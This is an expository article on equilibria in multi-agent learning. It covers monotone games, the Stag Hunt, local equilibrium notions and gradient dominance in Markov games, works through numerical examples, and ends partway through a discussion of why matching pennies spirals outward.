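# Local and global equilibria in multi-agent learning when uniqueness or monotonicity fails

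## Games, learning, and the conditions behind global guarantees

Multi-agent learning is the study of learners that adapt at the same time and whose rewards depend on one another's actions. Examples include firms that adjust their output to one another and reinforcement-learning agents that share an environment. Game theory describes such situations by their equilibria, which are outcomes that no participant has reason to leave on its own. When participants change their behaviour step by step, the main questions are whether they end at an equilibrium, from which starting points, and at which equilibrium if there are several. Strictly monotone games have a single equilibrium, and simple learning rules reach it from any starting point. Many games of practical interest are not strictly monotone, and explaining which of these guarantees can fail for them requires some definitions.

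### Players, payoffs and equilibria

A game has N players. Player i picks a strategy x_i from a set of allowed strategies and receives a payoff u_i(x_i; x_−i), where x_−i lists the other players' strategies. The list of all strategies, x = (x_1, …, x_N), is a strategy profile. In a finite game, each player has finitely many actions, x_i is a mixed strategy that assigns a probability to each action, and the payoff is an expected value. Mixing turns a finite game into a continuous one in which each player's payoff is linear in their own probabilities.

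A Nash equilibrium is a profile x* in which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change. That is, u_i(x*_i; x*_−i) ≥ u_i(x_i; x*_−i) for every player i and every allowed x_i. Nash proved in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* that every finite game has at least one in mixed strategies. Rosen (1965) extended this result in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* to concave games, where strategies come from convex, bounded sets and each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy.

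Learners seldom land exactly on an equilibrium, so the theory also needs a measure of distance from one. In an ε-Nash equilibrium no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The exploitability of a profile is the most that any player could gain that way:

exploitability(x) = max over i and x′_i of [u_i(x′_i; x_−i) − u_i(x)].

It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and a profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is at most ε. (Some authors add up the players' gains instead of taking the largest, which changes the numbers but not the zero.)

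The standard model for applications that unfold over time is the stochastic game, or Markov game. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) defines it in the usual form. There is a finite set of states, and in each state all players act at once. Their joint action determines every player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy assigns probabilities to its actions in each state, and the player's value is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor below one. A Nash policy is a joint policy from which no player can raise its own value by deviating alone. Fink showed in 1964 that every finite discounted stochastic game has a Nash policy that depends only on the current state. An ordinary finite game is the special case with one state and a single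 round of play. With more states, a player's policy affects both which states it reaches and what it does in them, and its value is in general no longer concave in its own policy.

### Learning by gradients

In gradient learning each player works out how its payoff would change if it moved its own strategy a little while the others stood still, and then takes a small step in the direction that raises it. The payoff gradient field v collects these directions:

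v(x) = (v_1(x), …, v_N(x)), where v_i(x) = ∇_{x_i} u_i(x).

The update is x ← x + βv(x) with a small step size β. If the step leads outside the allowed set, the player moves to the nearest allowed strategy. In a finite game, v_i lists the payoff each of player i's actions would earn against the others' current play. In a stochastic game, applying the same update to the policy parameters gives the multi-agent policy gradient method. Real learners have only noisy estimates of v, usually modelled as v plus random errors that average to zero.

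Although the update looks like gradient ascent, each component of v differentiates a different payoff, so v is not in general the gradient of any single function, and the guarantees of optimisation do not carry over. Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016), in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*, note that play need not converge to a Nash equilibrium when every player uses a no-regret rule (one that does as well, on average and in the long run, as the best fixed strategy in hindsight). Such learning can cycle even in simple finite games.

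What can be said in general concerns the equilibrium itself. If x* is a Nash equilibrium, then

⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed profile x,

where ⟨a, b⟩ is the inner product, positive when two arrows point in broadly the same direction. If some player's gradient pointed towards an allowed strategy, a small move that way would pay. In a concave game the converse holds too, so this inequality describes the Nash equilibria completely. Readers who go to the literature on variational inequalities, the general theory of such conditions, should watch the sign. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, for example, work with F = −v, and every inequality turns round.

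### Rosen's condition and the pull towards a single equilibrium

A game is monotone if ⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ 0 for all profiles x and y, and strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever x and y differ. With one player, monotonicity means that the payoff is concave, so its slope never increases as the strategy increases. With several players, it also limits how strongly one player's move can change another's incentives.

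Rosen's condition, diagonal strict concavity, is slightly more general. In the statement of Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, each player's gradient first gets a positive weight r_i, which gives the field g(x, r) = (r_1v_1(x), …, r_Nv_N(x)). The condition is that for some choice of weights

⟨g(x, r) − g(y, r), x − y⟩ < 0 for all distinct x and y.

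When all weights equal one, this condition is strict monotonicity. By Rosen's theorem, a concave game that meets the weighted condition has exactly one equilibrium.

Uniqueness follows from strict monotonicity. Suppose x* and y* are both equilibria. Then ⟨v(x*), y* − x*⟩ ≤ 0 and ⟨v(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≤ 0. Adding these and rearranging gives ⟨v(x*) − v(y*), x* − y*⟩ ≥ 0. Strict monotonicity makes the left side negative unless x* = y*, so the two equilibria are the same. The equilibrium inequality also holds for each player separately, so the weighted version follows by multiplying player i's inequality by r_i and adding as before.

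The same inequality makes learning converge. Let x follow v continuously, as in Rosen's own dynamic model. Half the squared distance to x* then changes at the rate ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩, which equals

⟨v(x) − v(x*), x − x*⟩ + ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩.

The first term is negative by strict monotonicity, and the second is at most zero because x* is an equilibrium. So the distance to x* shrinks from every starting point, and moving back to the nearest allowed strategy never increases it.

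A market with two firms shows the pull in numbers. Firm i produces a quantity x_i between 0 and 10 at no cost, and the price is 12 − x1 − x2. Its profit is u_i = x_i(12 − x1 − x2), so

v(x) = (12 − 2x1 − x2, 12 − x1 − 2x2),

which vanishes at (4, 4). If d is the difference between two profiles, the monotonicity expression is −(d1² + d2² + (d1 + d2)²), negative unless d is zero. Now start far off, at (10, 1), with step size 0.2. There v is (−9, 0), and the next profiles are (8.2, 1), (7.12, 1.36) and roughly (6.40, 1.79). The second firm does not move at first, because 1 happens to be its best reply to 10; it starts to expand once the first firm cuts back. The distance to (4, 4) goes from 6.71 to 5.16, 4.09 and 3.26. Each step shrinks it by at least a fifth, wherever the process starts, and after twenty steps it is below 0.08.

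The bound of a fifth per step comes from strong monotonicity, a stricter condition than strict monotonicity. A game is strongly monotone if the expression above is at most −μ‖d‖² for some μ > 0, and here the bound holds with μ = 1. Strong monotonicity gives convergence rates, and *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos, 2026) cites a mean-square error that falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps, even with noisy gradients. With strict monotonicity alone, Mertikopoulos and Zhou still prove that the strategies actually played, not just their average over time, converge with probability 1 under noise.

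*Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021) lists convex-concave zero-sum games and zero-sum polymatrix games as monotone, and Cournot oligopolies, including the two-firm market, as strictly monotone. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate matrix game against every other player and adds up the results. However, Mertikopoulos and Zhou studied Cournot games in which the price falls at a different rate b_i for each firm's output. When they drew these rates at random between 0 and 1, their second-derivative test for monotonicity succeeded only 65% to 75% of the time. The test fails, for instance, when b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.05.

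Rosen's weights resolve this problem. With r_i = b_i, the matrix of derivatives of the weighted field has −b_ib_j off the diagonal and −2b_i² on it, so it is negative definite for any positive rates. The equilibrium is therefore unique, and under plain gradient learning the distance to it, measured with the same weights, still shrinks. The matrix test is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Altman and colleagues give a game in which two bidders share a resource in proportion to their bids. Its equilibrium is unique, but at points where one bid is zero, the test fails for every choice of weights.

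### The Stag Hunt

The standard example of a game outside the family is the Stag Hunt, which goes back to a passage in Rousseau. In the version in Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities with which the two hunters choose stag. The first hunter's expected payoff is 4p1p2 + 3(1 − p1), or 3 + p1(4p2 − 3), and the second's is the same with the roles exchanged. Hence

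v(p1, p2) = (4p2 − 3, 4p1 − 3).

A hunter gains by choosing stag more often exactly when the other hunter chooses stag with probability above 3/4. Since v(1, 1) = (1, 1) and v(0, 0) = (−3, −3), the inner product of v(1, 1) − v(0, 0) with (1, 1) − (0, 0) is 4 + 4 = 8. Monotonicity requires this to be at most zero, so it fails. Weighting the players by positive r1 and r2 doesn't help, because the inner product becomes 4r1 + 4r2, which is still positive.

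There are three equilibria. At (1, 1) both gradients are positive, but neither hunter's probability of choosing stag can exceed 1. At (0, 0) both gradients are negative, but neither probability can fall below 0. At (3/4, 3/4) both gradients are zero, because each hunter's mixture leaves the other indifferent. There are no other equilibria, because the best reply to a probability above 3/4 is 1 and the best reply to a probability below 3/4 is 0, so following the replies leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0).

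Each hunter gets 4 at (1, 1) and 3 at the other two equilibria. But hare is the cautious choice, as Skyrms points out. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare.

Only two of the three equilibria are stable under gradient learning. At (0.8, 0.8) the field is (0.2, 0.2), and both hunters move up to stag. At (0.7, 0.7) it is (−0.2, −0.2), and both move down to hare. The two corners are stable in the sense that ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ is negative at every other nearby profile x, so learning that starts close to x* is pulled towards it. The mixed equilibrium is unstable because if both hunters move away from it by the same small amount in the same direction, the deviation grows.

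Exploitability does not reflect any of this. It is zero at all three equilibria, about 0.03 at (0.74, 0.74), where learning moves toward hare, and 0.06 at (0.9, 0.9), where learning moves toward stag.

### Uniqueness and monotonicity are different things

Strict monotonicity implies a single equilibrium, which makes it tempting to treat the two conditions as one. They come apart in both directions.

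| | One equilibrium | Several equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| **Monotone** | The two-firm market: (4, 4) | Matching pennies with a duplicated action |
| **Not monotone** | u1 = u2 = x1x2, each strategy any real number: (0, 0) | The Stag Hunt: (1, 1), (0, 0), (3/4, 3/4) |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the second player has two identical ways of showing tails, they must still show heads half the time in equilibrium, but they can split the other half between the two tails actions in any proportion, so there are infinitely many equilibria. The game is still monotone, because in any two-player zero-sum matrix game the players' cross-terms cancel and ⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ is exactly zero for all x and y. Monotone games can also lack a unique equilibrium without duplicated actions. Bailey (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria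 in Multiagent Matrix Games*, shows that a zero-sum polymatrix game with unbounded strategies never has a unique equilibrium when the players' strategies have an odd number of dimensions in total.

Having several equilibria causes less trouble in a monotone game than in the Stag Hunt. In a monotone game, x* is an equilibrium exactly when ⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for all x. Each of these inequalities is linear in x*, so the equilibria form one convex set and cannot be isolated from one another as they are in the Stag Hunt. However, the inner product may still be zero at some x, and there the gradient does not pull learning towards x*.

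The lower left cell is perhaps the less expected one. If both players receive x1x2, the field is v = (x2, x1), which vanishes only at (0, 0). Monotonicity fails because ⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ is 2d1d2, which is positive whenever the two strategies change in the same direction. Bailey shows that such coordination games almost always have exactly one equilibrium as long as no player controls more than half of the dimensions. Even with a unique equilibrium, learning from (0.1, 0.1) makes both strategies grow without limit. The uniqueness also depends on the strategies being unbounded. If they are confined to the interval from −1 to 1, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are also equilibria.

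Learning can still converge globally in a game that has a unique equilibrium but is not monotone. In the simplest case of an example in Mertikopoulos and Zhou, a single player has payoff 1 − √(1 + x) on the interval from 0 to 1. The slope rises with x, which violates monotonicity, but it is negative everywhere, so every gradient step moves x toward the unique best point, 0. Evidently a condition weaker than monotonicity can support a global guarantee, but uniqueness alone is not enough.

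### Three meanings of "local"

Outside the monotone family, guarantees tend to come with the word "local" attached, and the literature uses it for three separate things.

A local equilibrium is a profile in which no player gains by a *small* change of its own strategy. For example, a single player's payoff curve might have a peak of height 3 at x = 0 and a peak of height 4 at x = 1, with a dip between them. The lower peak is a local equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the player would gain 1 by jumping to the higher peak. In a concave game, every local equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by a small change cannot gain by a large one. The Stag Hunt is concave, so all three of its local equilibria are Nash equilibria.

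A local convergence theorem guarantees that learning reaches x* if it starts close enough to x*, which may be a Nash equilibrium in the full sense. Giannou and colleagues proved such a theorem in 2022 for policy gradients near stable Nash policies. Shcherbinin and colleagues build on this result and stress that it does not determine which equilibrium the learners reach from an arbitrary start. In the Stag Hunt, for example, both pure equilibria have a local guarantee.

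A stable outcome may not be the best available. In the Stag Hunt, when both players hunt hare, neither can gain by any change of its own, small or large, and learning returns to this outcome after a small disturbance. Yet both would be better off hunting stag together. The payoffs are 3 for hare and 4 for stag, the same as the heights on the curve with two peaks, but here neither player can reach the higher payoff alone. Learning can often end at the worse outcome. In a continuous version of the game, *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (2026) reports that plain gradient learning ended at hare from 45 of 81 starting points and at stag from the other 36.

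On the curve with two peaks, all three meanings apply to the lower peak, which may be why writers conflate them. In the two-firm market, they do not all apply to the equilibrium at (4, 4). It is a full Nash equilibrium, gradient learning reaches it from every starting point, and each firm earns 16. If each produced 3 instead, each would earn 18, but either firm could then gain by producing more, and gradient learning would return them to (4, 4).

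## What counts as a local equilibrium

So far, a local equilibrium has meant a profile in which no player gains by a small change to its own strategy. The literature has several precise versions of this idea. Some versions exist in every well-behaved game, others may not, and papers sometimes use the same name for two of them.

The weakest kind of local equilibrium is the first-order stationary point, a profile x* that satisfies the equilibrium inequality ⟨v(x*), x − x*⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed x. In a concave game, only Nash equilibria satisfy it. Without concavity, the inequality constrains only the slopes of the payoffs at x*. In the interior of the strategy set the slopes must be zero, and on the boundary they may point outwards.

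In a local Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy has some neighbourhood in which no other strategy earns that player more while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Every local Nash equilibrium is first-order stationary, for the same reason that every Nash equilibrium is. But some first-order stationary points are not local Nash equilibria, as a small example shows.

### A game with two peaks

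Player 1 picks a number x, player 2 picks a number y, and the payoffs are

u1 = −(x² − 1)² + x/4 and u2 = −(y − x)².

Player 2 only wants to match player 1. Player 1's payoff ignores y and has two peaks, one near −1 and one near 1, with the term x/4 tilting the curve in favour of the right-hand one. The gradient field is

v(x, y) = (−4x³ + 4x + 1/4, 2(x − y)).

The second component is zero when y = x. The first is zero at three values of x, so the game has three first-order stationary points.

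| x = y | Payoff of player 1 | Second derivative of u1 in x | What the profile is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.967 | −0.246 | −7.2 | Local Nash, not Nash |
| −0.063 | −1.008 | 4.0 | First-order stationary only |
| 1.030 | 0.254 | −8.7 | Nash |

At the middle point, player 1 is at the bottom of the dip between the peaks, so any small move raises its payoff. At the left-hand peak, any small move lowers its payoff, but jumping to the other peak would raise it by 0.254 + 0.246 = 0.50. Player 2 already matches player 1 and can't gain by deviating, so the exploitability of the profile is 0.50.

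Starting from −0.967, player 1 does better only if the new x lies between 0.61 and 1.33, so the move must be longer than about 1.6 and shorter than about 2.3. A player who tries only changes of up to 1 will find that they are all worse and has no evidence that a better strategy exists. Gradient learning with small steps also misses the better strategy from any start with x below −0.063, because it climbs to the left-hand peak, and y follows.

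### Strict and differential equilibria

In a strict local Nash equilibrium, every small change makes the player who tries it worse off, where the plain definition also allows ties. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, add a version that needs only derivatives. A profile is a differential Nash equilibrium if v(x*) = 0 and the matrix of second derivatives of each player's payoff in its own strategy is negative definite, meaning that the payoff curves downwards in every direction that the player controls. (They write the players as minimising costs, so their signs are the opposite.)

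Every differential Nash equilibrium is a strict local Nash equilibrium. The converse fails for a single player with payoff −x⁴, whose peak at 0 is strict although the second derivative there is zero. The differential version is easier to check because it requires only derivatives at a single point, whereas checking a Nash equilibrium means comparing payoffs over the whole strategy set.

Both peaks in the example are differential Nash equilibria, but none of the three equilibria of the Stag Hunt is. The gradients are not zero at the two corners, and the second derivatives are zero at the mixed equilibrium because each hunter's payoff is linear in its own probability. The corners are still strict local Nash equilibria, but the differential definition is not designed for equilibria on the boundary.

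A differential Nash equilibrium need not be isolated, whereas in ordinary optimisation a peak with a negative definite second derivative always is. Ratliff and colleagues give the example of Betty and Sue, who heat adjoining rooms. Written as payoffs, their objectives are u1 = x1x2 − x1²/2 and u2 = x1x2 − x2²/2. Each does best by matching the other, so every profile on the line x1 = x2 is a differential Nash equilibrium.

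Ratliff and colleagues exclude such cases by also requiring the matrix of derivatives of v at x* to be invertible. They call such an equilibrium non-degenerate, and prove that it is isolated and that it still exists, moving only slightly, after small smooth changes to the payoffs. In Betty and Sue's game, by contrast, changing Betty's coupling term to a·x1x2 with any a other than 1 removes every equilibrium on the line except (0, 0).

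Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry report in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) that in almost all games with twice-differentiable payoffs, every local Nash equilibrium is a non-degenerate differential one. "Almost all" refers to the space of all such payoffs, so a family of games with a fixed structure can consist entirely of exceptions. Finite games are one such family, because each player's expected payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy and so cannot have a negative definite second derivative.

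### A tolerance and a radius

Because an algorithm can only deliver an approximate answer, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) uses the (ε, δ)-local equilibrium, in which no player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ. The paper defines it for two players with opposed interests, but the same definition works for any number of players.

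The left-hand peak of the example is an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium for every positive ε when δ is below about 1.57. At δ = 1.7 it qualifies only if ε is above 0.21, and for δ of 2 or more, only if ε is above 0.50. A claim to have found an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium therefore means little without the values of ε and δ.

Daskalakis and colleagues separate three regimes. Let G bound how steep the payoffs are and L bound how fast their slopes change.

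- If δ < ε/G, every profile qualifies, because no change of length δ can alter a payoff by ε.
- If δ < √(2ε/L), every first-order stationary point qualifies. The slope at such a point offers no improvement, and the curvature can add at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε.
- If δ is comparable to the size of the strategy set, the definition is close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Most of the theory concerns the middle regime, where a local equilibrium is a weaker notion than its name suggests. In the two-peak game, the bottom of the dip is a (0.02, 0.1)-local equilibrium even though it is player 1's worst choice in its neighbourhood, because moving by 0.1 gains slightly less than 0.02.

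### When one player moves first

All these definitions assume that players act at the same time. In adversarial training, one party picks a classifier and the other then picks the disturbance that hurts it most. For such problems, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, propose the local minimax point. Player 1 picks x to make f(x, y) small, and player 2 sees x and picks y to make it large. The point (x*, y*) is local minimax if y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·) and x* is a local minimum of

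g_r(x) = the largest value of f(x, y) over all y within distance r of y*,

for every small enough r. The first mover thus compares strategies on the assumption that the second mover will adjust, though only locally.

In a game where player 1 chooses x to minimize f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y² and player 2 chooses y to maximize it, (0, 0) is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. If y stays at 0, moving x away from 0 lowers f, so player 1 gains by moving. If player 2 can respond to x, the best reply is y = 2.5x and f becomes 5.25x², so player 1 does worse by moving.

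Jin and colleagues prove that every local Nash equilibrium is local minimax. They also show that when the second mover learns much faster than the first, the points where gradient learning can settle are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases.

A first mover's best choice need not be a stationary point. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii, Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) gives the example f(x, y) = xy − y³/3, where x is any real number and y lies between −2 and 2. The only first-order stationary point is (0, 0). It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because at x = 0 player 2 gains by lowering y. A first mover who commits to x = 0 loses 8/3 when player 2 replies with y = −2, while committing to x = 1 limits the loss to 2/3. But the slope of f in x is not zero at player 2's best replies to x = 1, so learners who move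 simultaneously would drift away from that choice.

### Which of these must exist

First-order stationary points exist whenever v is continuous and the strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded. A gradient step followed by a move back to the nearest allowed profile is a continuous map from the set of allowed profiles to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some profile maps to itself. A profile maps to itself exactly when it is first-order stationary, meaning that no player has an allowed move that improves their payoff to first order.

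No such theorem holds for the stronger notions, as a pursuit game mentioned by Daskalakis and colleagues shows. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 wants to minimize (x − y)² and player 2 wants to maximize it. For any y, player 1 can improve with a small move unless x = y. But at x = y player 2's payoff is at its minimum, so any move by player 2 raises it. Therefore the game has no local Nash equilibrium, although every profile with x = y is first-order stationary.

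Allowing approximate equilibria does not help if the radius is large. Player 1 can gain (x − y)² by matching y. Player 2 can move to a point at least 1/2 away from x and so gain at least 1/4 − (x − y)². The two gains sum to at least 1/4, so at least one is 1/8 or more, and every profile has exploitability of at least 1/8.

There is no local minimax point either. Player 2, who moves second, has local best replies at 0 and 1, and player 1 always gains by moving closer to the one player 2 chooses. Once player 1 reaches it, that reply is no longer a local maximum. There is an equilibrium if player 2 randomises, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability while player 1 stays at 1/2. A learner that adjusts a single number cannot represent that random choice.

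| Notion | What it implies | Must exist on bounded convex sets? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Local Nash | No |
| Differential Nash equilibrium | Strict local Nash | No |
| Strict local Nash equilibrium | Local Nash | No |
| Local Nash equilibrium | First-order stationary; local minimax in two-player zero-sum games | No |
| Local minimax point | First-order stationary | No |
| First-order stationary point | (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if δ < √(2ε/L) | Yes |

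The term "local Nash equilibrium" has more than one meaning. In *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) write that local Nash equilibria always exist but are PPAD-hard to compute, while Jin and colleagues write that they may not exist. The two statements are compatible because Cai and colleagues use the term for first-order stationary points.

### When every stationary policy is a Nash policy

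In a finite Markov game, a player's value is generally not concave in its own policy, so one would expect the trouble with two peaks to appear there too. It does not, provided that each player adjusts its action probabilities directly, with a separate number for every action in every state, and that every state has a positive chance of a visit whatever the players do. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, state the reason as an inequality known as gradient dominance. For every joint policy π and every deviation π′_i of player i,

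V_i(π′_i; π_−i) − V_i(π_i; π_−i) ≤ C · max over π̄_i of ⟨∇_i V_i(π), π̄_i − π_i⟩.

The left side is player i's gain from a deviation of any size. The maximum on the right is the largest improvement predicted by player i's gradient at π, taken over all of its policies. At a first-order stationary policy that maximum is zero, so no player can gain by deviating and the policy is a Nash policy. If the maximum is at most ε, no player can gain more than Cε.

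The constant C, the mismatch coefficient, is the largest ratio between the expected numbers of visits to the same state under different joint policies.

To see where it comes from, hold the other players fixed. Let d(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s under π, and d′(s) the number after the deviation. Let A_i(s, a) be the advantage of action a, which is what player i gains by playing a once in state s and then returning to π_i. Two standard identities hold:

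- the gain from deviating to π′_i is the sum over states of d′(s) · Σ_a π′_i(a|s) A_i(s, a);
- the improvement that the gradient promises towards π̄_i is the sum over states of d(s) · Σ_a π̄_i(a|s) A_i(s, a).

The sums differ only in how they weight the states. Let π̄_i choose, in each state, the action with the largest advantage. Each state then contributes at least zero to the second sum, and no deviation can do better in any state. Replacing the weights d by d′ multiplies a state's contribution by at most C, which gives the inequality.

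A one-player game shows why the condition on visits matters. In state A the player can stop and receive 1, or go on to state B, where one action gives 4 and the other gives 0. Let p be the probability of going on and q the probability of choosing the better action in B. If play always begins in A, the value is 1 + p(4q − 1). This has a local maximum of 1 at p = q = 0, but the value at p = q = 1 is 4. At the local maximum the player never visits B, so the gradient doesn't indicate which action is better there.

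If 1% of episodes begin in B instead, the slope in q at p = q = 0 becomes 0.04 and the false peak disappears. The best deviation gains 3.01, about 75 times the gain estimated from the gradient. C is 100, so the inequality holds but is loose. A learner with noisy estimates could take a long time to notice a slope of 0.04. In general, C can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)·ρ), where γ is the discount factor and ρ is the starting probability of the least likely state. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1,000.

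Because of the inequality, every local equilibrium in these games is a Nash equilibrium, so the first meaning of "local" no longer applies, but the second still does. In the Stag Hunt, for example, C is 1 because there is only one state, but learners end at stag or hare depending on where they start.

Gradient dominance gives a much stronger guarantee with a single learner, because gradient ascent increases one function whose stationary points are all global maxima. In a game, the inequality bounds how much one player can gain while the others' policies stay fixed, but during learning the others change their policies too. For this reason, Giannou and colleagues prove convergence only near Nash policies that satisfy further conditions, and in linear-quadratic games Mazumdar and colleagues found many Nash equilibria that policy gradient almost surely avoids.

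### Why neural-network policies are different

The proof assumed that the player has a policy π̄_i that picks the best action in every state independently, and that the player can move straight towards it. Both assumptions hold when the policy is a table of probabilities, but both may fail in a restricted class of policies.

Suppose a player has two actions and must use the same action probabilities in two equally likely states. The first action earns 1 in the first state, the second earns 1 in the second state, and both earn 0 otherwise. Every policy that meets this constraint earns 1/2 on average, so every one is stationary. A policy that could choose separately in each state would earn 1. The stationary points are therefore equilibria only with respect to the constrained class of policies.

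A local equilibrium can fail to be global even when the policy class contains the best deviation. Suppose there is a single state with three actions, whose payoffs are 3, 0 and 4, and a policy with one parameter θ. As θ goes from 0 to 1, the policy shifts from the first action to the second, and as θ goes from 1 to 2, it shifts from the second to the third. The best policy is in the class, at θ = 2. But at θ = 0 the player's payoff is 3 and every small increase in θ lowers it, so θ = 0 is a local equilibrium. With a tabular policy, the player could move probability directly from the first action to the third and gain immediately. The payoff has separate peaks at θ = 0 and θ = 2 only because of the parametrisation.

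A neural network computes action probabilities from shared weights, so both problems can occur. By the chain rule, the gradient in the weights is the gradient in the table multiplied by the transposed matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the weights, and this product can be zero when the table gradient is not. A zero gradient in the weights would still imply a first-order stationary table if small changes in the weights could produce every small change in the table. A network with fewer weights than states cannot meet that condition, and networks are useful largely because they have far fewer. Cai and colleagues accordingly classify games between deep networks as non-concave games, where a Nash equilibrium in the players' own strategies may not exist.

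### Beyond sums of rewards

*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the result that stationary and Nash policies are the same to general-utility Markov games, where players need not maximise a sum of rewards. Each player's utility is a function of the players' occupancy measures, which describe how often each player takes each action in each state. Such a utility can reward a player for imitating an expert, exploring widely, or helping a team cover an area evenly. In general, these goals cannot be written as a sum of fixed rewards.

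The same inequality holds when each utility is differentiable and jointly concave in all the occupancy measures, and the players visit every state with positive probability under every policy. Because of concavity, the gain from a deviation is at most the gain in a linear approximation of the utility at the current policy. A linear function of the occupancy measures is an ordinary sum of rewards, so the gain in the approximation is the gain from the same deviation in an ordinary Markov game with suitably chosen rewards, where gradient dominance applies.

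Existence follows from the same projected gradient map as before. Earlier proofs for this kind of game used best replies, which need not form a convex set of policies, so they needed a more elaborate fixed-point theorem. Barakat and colleagues need only Brouwer's theorem, because the map's fixed points are Nash policies in these games. They leave open what happens without joint concavity, for instance when one player's utility is the product of its own occupancy and another player's.

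## Conditions weaker than strict monotonicity that keep the guarantee global

Strict monotonicity is enough for learning to reach an equilibrium from every starting point, but it is not necessary, as the single player with payoff 1 − √(1 + x) showed. Several weaker conditions also give global guarantees. They differ in the algorithm they require, in its speed, and in whether the equilibrium is unique. Most of the proofs track the distance from the learners to an equilibrium x*. One gradient step, x⁺ = x + βv(x), changes it as follows:

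‖x⁺ − x*‖² = ‖x − x*‖² + 2β⟨v(x), x − x*⟩ + β²‖v(x)‖².

The middle term, the pull, is negative when the gradient points towards x*, and the last term, the overshoot, is never negative. Moving back to the nearest allowed strategy cannot increase the distance to x*, so learning gets closer to x* whenever the pull outweighs the overshoot.

### Strong monotonicity and co-coercivity

In a strongly monotone game, the pull toward x* grows with the squared distance to it, so each small enough step shrank the two firms' distance to equilibrium by a constant factor.

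A game is co-coercive if, for some λ > 0,

⟨v(x) − v(y), x − y⟩ ≤ −λ‖v(x) − v(y)‖² for all x and y.

Every strongly monotone game whose gradients change at a bounded rate meets this condition. The condition places no restriction on two profiles where the gradient v is the same, so a game that meets it can have many equilibria. If v(x*) = 0, the pull toward x* is at least λ times the squared size of the gradient, which outweighs the overshoot whenever the step size β is below 2λ. Plain gradient learning then never moves farther from any such equilibrium.

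Chandak and colleagues show that potential games with a smooth concave potential are co-coercive. They give a two-player example with payoffs u1 = −x1²/2 − x1x2 and u2 = −x2²/2 − x1x2. Both gradients equal −(x1 + x2), so every profile with x1 + x2 = 0 is an equilibrium. Gradient learning shrinks the sum of the strategies and leaves their difference unchanged. From (3, 1) it ends at (1, −1), where each player earns 0.5, and from (5, −1) it ends at (3, −3), where each earns 4.5. Convergence is global, but the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach and how much they earn there.

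Chandak and colleagues (2026) analyze this plain method when noise does not fade near the equilibria. They show that with steps proportional to t^(−2/3), the expected value of ‖v(x_t)‖² is at most of order log(t)/t^(1/3), and the strategies converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1. Earlier last-iterate results required the noise to vanish as the players approached equilibrium. The new rate is slow. After a million steps, log(t)/t^(1/3) is still 0.14, whereas 1/t, the rate in strongly monotone games, is one millionth. The theorem also assumes that an equilibrium exists, which is not guaranteed when strategies are unbounded.

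### Why matching pennies spirals outwards

Monotonicity alone allows the pull to be zero. In matching pennies with a stake of 1, let p be the probability of heads for the player who wins on a match, and q the other player's. Then

v(p, q) = (4(q − 1/2), −4(p − 1/2)).

The only equilibrium is (1/2, 1/2). At every other profile, v is perpendicular to the line from that profile to the equilibrium, because the players' cross-terms cancel. Each step therefore moves play farther from equilibrium, multiplying the distance by √(1 + 16β²).

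With β = 0.1 and a start at (0.6, 0.5), the next profiles are (0.6, 0.46), (0.584, 0.42) and (0.552, 0.386). After 22 steps the distance from (0.5, 0.5) has grown from 0.1 to 0.51. With smaller steps it grows more slowly, but it still grows.

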